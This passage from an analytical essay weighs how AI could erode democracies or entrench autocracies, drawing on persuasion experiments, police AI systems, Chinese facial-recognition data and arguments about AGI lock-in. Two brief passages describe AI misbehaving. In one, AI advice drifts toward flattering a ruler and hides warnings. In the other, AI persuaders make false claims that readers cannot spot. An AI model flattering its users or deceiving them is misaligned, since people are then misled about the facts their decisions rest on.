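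One objection is that people who lose their jobs to AI would still have votes, property and legal rights, which don't depend on labour. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet governments court them because they vote. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, would have an income that didn't depend on wages. People may therefore keep some influence after losing their jobs. But rights also depend on officials and soldiers who will uphold them. If a ruler can replace those people with AI too, the objection fails, because the ruler no longer needs their cooperation to override rights or stage a coup.

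Another objection is that an existing democracy may not need the conditions that created it. Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can also raise money without taxing much labour. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian despite their wealth. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The comparison is limited because oil states still need workers, soldiers and police, often including foreigners.

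The historical theory is also too weak to support the argument. Treisman found that Acemoglu and Robinson's full account, on which Garfinkel relies, fits only about 5 percent of democratizations. von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry, and points out that any single industrialist gained little from public education. He still concludes that automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies more than AI's other effects do. The case for this mechanism therefore rests on argument, with some support from history.

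### Persuasion in experiments and elections

The experimental evidence is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The table gives the effect, in points, of each group of human persuaders compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

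| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had every chance to win. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be chance. (AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the coaching experiment alone. Calculated the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0.)

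AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

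In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. So the effect extends beyond survey answers, though giving away a few pence is much easier than abandoning a party.

These results may not carry over to an election. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would spend talking with a campaign. The participants also heard from only one side. AI's effect faded too, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

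Suppose a campaign gets 5 percent of voters into such a conversation just before an election, and one in ten of those voters switches from the rival's side to its own. Its lead grows by 1 point. If the conversations take place ten months earlier and their effect on votes fades as much as the effect on opinions did, its lead grows by only about 0.15 points. If the rival campaign does the same, the two effects cancel out.

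Persuasion also differs from electoral tilt because it changes whom voters support. It would help a government entrench itself mainly if the government had better systems than its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the systems could also decide which positions the systems will argue for. To test the drift argument, researchers would need to find out whether AI can persuade a party's supporters not to punish a violation. Graham and Svolik's most realistic estimate of that punishment was only 3.5 points, so even a small effect could matter in a close race.

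Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, worries more about referendums that citizens initiate. AI can draft a legally sound proposal, find people likely to sign it and write a different message for each voter. The work involved once limited such campaigns to well-organised groups. His main illustration is an invented referendum in 2029, so his case rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. He also cites a fake recording of a Slovak candidate discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before the close 2023 election and which he says may have affected the result. He proposes a compulsory delay between a proposal qualifying for the ballot and the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect of messages fades, which gives some support to this idea, though a campaign could repeat its messages just before voting day.

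### Officials who rely on AI systems

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examine six AI systems that governments and police have used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They follow each through ten stages, from the first idea and purchase to testing, safeguards and present use. They search public documents, audits, interviews and press investigations for features that expand coercion or weaken oversight.

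In the United States, police can search data from licence-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. Businesses and homeowners' associations that use the cameras own the data they collect, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws on such data. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigations found the reasons were often too vague to audit. In Britain, police have wide discretion to decide when using live facial recognition vans is proportionate, because the rules are a patchwork of recommendations.

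A human check can also become a formality. Israel's army used a system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and a press investigation reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, which would leave little time to notice a mistake. The army says its analysts verify that targets meet its own rules and international law.

These observations are evidence that such features exist in democracies as well as autocracies. They can't show how common the features are, because Sania and colleagues chose six systems already classed as tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They also did not study features that protect accountability, leaving those for future research. The study can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes either. For example, a vague search log would be just as useless in an office that kept its records on paper. To isolate AI's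 effect, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with and without it, or the same agency before and after adopting it.

The study also doesn't show that any of these systems made an elected government harder to remove. To have that effect, police would have to use them for something like tracking opposition organisers or identifying journalists' sources. But a government that wanted to do so would already have the data and face only weak oversight, which could plausibly make such misuse easier.

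### AI that helps people monitor the government

Oversight worked for one of the systems in the same study. Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud and tested it before wider use. It wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and it performed worse than the city's existing method. The city dropped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits. Sania and colleagues suggest that clear test results make it easier for officials to withdraw a system without losing face.

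AI can also make it easier to monitor the government. Reporters can use it to search millions of pages of contracts, courts can use it to find relevant passages in a large case file, and citizens can ask it what a bill would change. These uses matter most to people who can't afford experts. The drafting tools that worry Altman would also let a small group challenge a government without hiring a team of lawyers.

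Some of this already happens. In 2016 volunteers in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose program, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of Congress and publicly flags suspicious ones. There is also modest experimental evidence. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2026) reports that chatbots help people learn about politics, but no more than searching the internet does.

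Cheap monitoring could be most useful against gradual breaches. In the earlier example, where at least six of ten groups must act together, the chance that six or more recognised a packed commission as a breach was 17 percent. If AI raised each group's chance of recognising it from 40 to 60 percent, that figure would rise to 63 percent. The groups would still have to trust the same findings. If each party had its own system that raised alarms only about the other side, people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

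A monitor also needs information, and governments control much of it. Rosie can check expense claims only because Brazil publishes them. Someone also has to act on what the monitor finds, so AI is a poor substitute for an independent court or legislature. The claim that AI will strengthen accountability overall therefore rests on argument as much as the opposite claim does. In elections, at least, a party rarely has a new campaign tool to itself for long, because rivals copy whatever seems to work.

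### Thresholds, shocks and restoring forces

The threshold equation shows why these mechanisms would have different effects. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.6, a shock pushed a country from 0.9 to 0.7. The country takes 3.7 units of time to climb back to 0.8, after which a second shock of the same size would not push it below the threshold.

A loss of bargaining power would raise the threshold. If the threshold rose to 0.75, a country at 0.7 would slide toward autocracy even without a second shock. The threshold would probably rise slowly, as automation spread, and the change could affect many democracies at once.

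Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would mainly make the shocks larger. A takeover that needs only a few people could push a country from 0.9 to well below 0.6 in a single step, even if the country would have recovered quickly from smaller shocks. Safeguards have to prevent such a shock, because the courts and voters that normally push back may no longer be able to.

AI in administration would weaken a restoring force if it made abuses harder to trace. If the push back toward democracy were half as strong, the climb from 0.7 to 0.8 would take 7.4 units of time instead of 3.7. With shocks arriving at random, one every ten units on average, the chance of a second shock during the climb would rise from 31 to 52 percent. If AI instead helped citizens and courts push back twice as hard, that chance would fall from 31 to 17 percent.

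AI persuasion would also weaken a restoring force if it let a government keep supporters who would otherwise desert it after a violation. If both sides have equally good AI systems, the more likely result is larger swings in opinion, which can remove a government that has tilted elections as well as bring one to power.

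## Judging whether AI makes autocracies harder to end

Autocracies have ended through revolts, coups, the deaths of leaders and rulers' own mistakes. Better AI might help a ruler stop a revolt earlier, watch his generals more closely, prepare a safer succession or avoid a disastrous decision. The best evidence is about protest in China. The claims about coups, succession and mistakes are still supported mostly by argument.

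### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, ask whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition software in response to unrest, and whether the software reduces unrest. They take 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They match these to government contracts by prefecture, a unit between the province and the county. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

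Police bought more of this software in the quarter after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases were 0.2 standard deviations higher. But a booming city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget, so Beraja and colleagues also use local weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, the weather in a prefecture affects whether people protest there, and it should have little other effect on what the police order months later. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more cameras, and departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later.

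It is harder to tell whether the software reduced later unrest, because police bought more of it where there had already been unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare prefectures with different stocks of police AI during weather that tends to bring unrest. One standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock was average, but by 0.69, a quarter less, where it was one standard deviation above average. The reduction was larger where police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone didn't reduce unrest.

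This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Prefectures can't control the weather, but they do choose how much software to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in other ways. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the effect comes from police use, but chance could explain the gap between the two estimates. Police with better software might also keep more protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely because they find similar results for types of event that differ in political sensitivity.

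They also find that the purchases helped the firms. A firm that won its first police contract after a quarter of high unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. So unrest leads to purchases that lead to new software, which may in turn prevent unrest. This is a kind of compounding inside an autocracy. Beraja and colleagues caution that most of the new products are small advances, and they don't claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

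Fewer protests also don't necessarily make a regime last longer. In November 2022, after almost a decade of such purchases, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks and stayed in power.

### From protest to revolt

Surveillance could either prevent a revolt or cause one in Kuran's model of hidden opposition. In the example where one protester sets off nine others, nobody protests if the police identify and arrest the first protester in advance. But if the arrest angers the other nine, so that each needs one fewer companion than before, one of them will protest alone and the other eight will follow.

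Even accurate surveillance can produce many wrongful arrests. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a city of a million would organise a protest, and a system flags 90 percent of these organisers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and almost 10,000 other people. If the police arrested everyone flagged, then for every organiser they would also arrest about eleven people who had planned nothing. This could be dangerous for the ruler, since violence that strengthens the opposition is among the most common mistakes on Treisman's list. Warnings would anger fewer people than arrests but might also deter fewer.

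*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a wider range of uses. It tests ChatGPT on seven kinds of request that could help someone build a surveillance system, and collects reports of real use. Russia's Oculus project uses automated text detection to filter online content and monitor people who share banned material. OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media and to draft promotional material about sending the tool's output to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. OpenAI could stop these users only because they relied on its service, so a government with its own models would not face this obstacle.

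Two of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined are in autocracies. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine personal records and flag people for investigation. Sfera is a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro. Studies like this one show that AI is being used for more kinds of repression, but not that it makes autocracies last longer. To test that, researchers would need to compare autocracies that adopted these systems with similar ones that didn't, and count how many in each group became democracies.

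### Coups, successors and mistakes

A ruler may gain more from watching his allies than from watching the public. In the earlier example, 32 of 100 leaders survived five years of possible coups. If AI monitoring halved the yearly chance of a coup, 59 would survive. Von Knebel adds that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely.

But someone has to run the monitoring, and that person is well placed to plot against the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at a private dinner. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could help a leader overthrow a democracy, and it would also remove many of the people who might later turn on him. Still, autocracies that end by force seldom become democracies, so preventing coups would do more to keep dictators in office than to prevent transitions to democracy.

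AI might also help a regime survive its leader's death, for instance by continuing to enforce his orders while possible successors compete. This would make little difference in the first year after the death, because most regimes already survive that year. The effect could be larger over the following decade, when a successor might otherwise decide to reform.

Von Knebel also argues that AI could fix autocracies' poor processing of information. Whether it does depends on where the data come from. In the example of failed harvests, a system trained on the officials' reports would miss the failures they hid, but one that estimated harvests from satellite images could find them. Satellites can't measure loyalty, though, and people who know that the state is watching them have more reason to hide what they think.

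An AI system's advice can also become biased toward what a ruler wants to hear. Developers often train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In an autocracy, engineers may also fear punishment if their system contradicts the ruler. Suppose a ruler considers 100 plans, 20 of which would fail, and an unbiased system warns him about 16 of those. If he goes ahead whenever he gets no warning, he launches 4 failing plans. If the engineers suppress half of the warnings, he launches 12. He may also trust the system more than he would trust a nervous minister, and so stop asking anyone else.

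AI should therefore help rulers most with decisions they can check against independent measurements. A ruler can check a harvest forecast within a year, but Galtieri could only test his assumption that Britain wouldn't fight for the Falklands by invading them.

### The case for a permanent autocracy

If AI closed every exit from autocracy, autocracy would become an absorbing state, one that a country never leaves after entering it. Part of the argument that this could happen is older than modern AI. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's regime fell to military defeat in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

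Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it. If it has freer rivals, it must either expose future leaders to foreign ideas, which weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore sees the main dangers as any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement toward a world government, which would have no rivals. One reader objected that a world government would also lack the foreign enemy that would-be dictators often use to justify emergency powers.

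Caplan's examples illustrate the end of totalitarian rule better than the end of autocracy. Mao's party still governs China, and the Soviet party held power for 38 years after Stalin's death.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, describe a technology that could solve the succession problem. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Applied to an autocracy, the argument runs:

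1. The founders record the regime's goals in digital form.
2. AI systems keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly and repair any copy that has changed.
3. Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the regime no longer needs each new generation to share the founders' beliefs.
4. The regime is strong enough that no foreign power can overthrow it.

Step 2 is the easiest to defend. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption each year, independently of the others, and the regime restores whatever version most copies share. The chance that most copies are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and about 1 in 2 billion with eleven.

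Such a regime could be possible but still unlikely. In Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither number comes from data on such regimes. Holden Karnofsky believes that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he lists this claim among the weakest points of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

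### Where the argument could fail

Comparing copies protects the wording of the goals but doesn't ensure good decisions. If the founders wrote a bad rule, every copy contains it, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A fixed limit on grain reserves, for example, might work for decades and then cause a famine after a new crop disease. Finnveden and colleagues would expect a sufficiently capable system to pursue the founders' broader aims sensibly, but if it misunderstood those aims, nobody could overrule it.

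The regime could avoid this by letting someone amend the goals. Rivals would then have reason to fight for that power, and a reformer who gained it could end the regime, much as Gorbachev's reforms unintentionally ended Communist rule. An autocracy meant to be permanent must therefore either give up the ability to correct its founders' mistakes or leave a way for someone to change it.

Splits among the people who control the AI also threaten the regime. If one person has control, he has to pass it on before he dies. If several share it, any of them may fear that the others will lock him out, which gives him a reason to act first. Requiring three of five leaders to approve every major order would not remove that fear, because three could agree to exclude the other two. If such conflicts had a 1 percent chance of leading to democracy each year, the chance of this happening within a century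 would be 63 percent. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to keep its yearly risk of ending, from all causes combined, below 0.07 percent, about a thirtieth of the 2 percent exit rate in the earlier calculation.

Rivals abroad might also bring the regime down or force it to change. Von Knebel cites a study in which income per person rose by about 20 percent after democratization. He also notes that democracies have won a disproportionate share of their wars, perhaps partly because they choose them more carefully. Studies disagree on whether democracies are more innovative. AI could weaken these advantages. An autocracy whose AI did its research would also have less need to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas. The Chinese firms that started exporting after winning police contracts suggest that repression can even support innovation, at least in products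 the police want.

Foreign pressure doesn't reliably bring democracy either, as Maduro's removal showed. The rivals might also disappear. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme case in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A government that controlled such an economy might have no rivals to fear. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

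### What a lower exit rate does in the long run

The effect on the world's mix of regimes depends on the share of democracies that fall each year (a) and the share of autocracies that become democratic each year (b). The table starts from a = 1.5 percent and b = 2 percent. Its last column shows how long the share of countries that are democracies takes to get halfway from any starting level to its long-run level.

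| Assumption | a | b | Long-run share of democracies | Years to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 1.5% | 2% | 57% | 19 |
| Falls double | 3% | 2% | 40% | 14 |
| Exits from autocracy halve | 1.5% | 1% | 40% | 27 |
| Both | 3% | 1% | 25% | 17 |
| No exits | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 46 |
| No exits, and falls are rare | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 690 |

Doubling a and halving b eventually lead to the same share of democracies, but doubling a works faster. If democracies start at 57 percent of countries, the share after 20 years is 46 percent if a doubles and 50 percent if b halves. For the next few decades, protecting existing democracies matters at least as much as keeping autocracies open to change.

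The exit rate matters most in the long run because if it reaches zero, half the democracies are gone in about 46 years and eventually none remain. Making democracies safer only delays this unless a reaches zero. But even a very low exit rate keeps democracies from disappearing. If a and b are both 0.1 percent, half of all countries are democracies in the long run.

This could happen even if only some autocracies became permanent. If 1 percent of the remaining autocracies became permanent each year while 2 percent still became democratic, half of the world's countries would be permanent autocracies in less than 200 years. A temporary halt in transitions to democracy would be less serious. If they stopped for 50 years and then resumed at 2 percent a year, the share of democracies would fall from 57 to 27 percent and then start to recover.

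By the same calculation, if democracies never fell and autocracies sometimes ended, every country would eventually be a democracy. Finnveden and colleagues' argument covers a wide variety of goals, which could include preserving a democratic constitution. But a democracy has to let citizens change their minds, so it can fix less of its future in advance than an autocracy can.

These inputs are illustrative. The starting rates are round numbers close to those of the late twentieth century, and nobody derived the doubling or halving from evidence about AI. The Chinese study can't show how much AI changes these rates, because it measured unrest in prefectures that remained under the same regime. Even a generous reading of the study implies a modest change. Unrest preceded at least three quarters of the democratizations in Treisman's data. If AI prevented a quarter of the democratizations that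 followed unrest, b would fall from 2 to about 1.6 percent, and the long-run share of democracies would fall from 57 to 52 percent.

To bring b to zero, AI would have to block every way an autocracy can end. Suppose that revolts, coups, successions and mistakes each account for a quarter of the 2 percent, and AI stops three of them from ending autocracies. The rate would fall to 0.5 percent, so autocracies would last 200 years on average, and a quarter of countries would still be democracies in the long run. In practice these causes overlap, because a mistake can start a revolt and a revolt can prompt a coup. Blocking one might therefore partly block another, or only change how the regime ends.

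We could detect a large drop in b fairly soon. With about 90 autocracies in the world and a 2 percent annual exit rate, we would expect about 18 to become democracies in a decade. If only nine did, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, though it would be more plausible if exits come in waves. To attribute the drop to AI, an analyst would also have to show that exits fell most in the autocracies that used AI most, after adjusting for how wealthy they were and how strong their security forces were before they adopted it.
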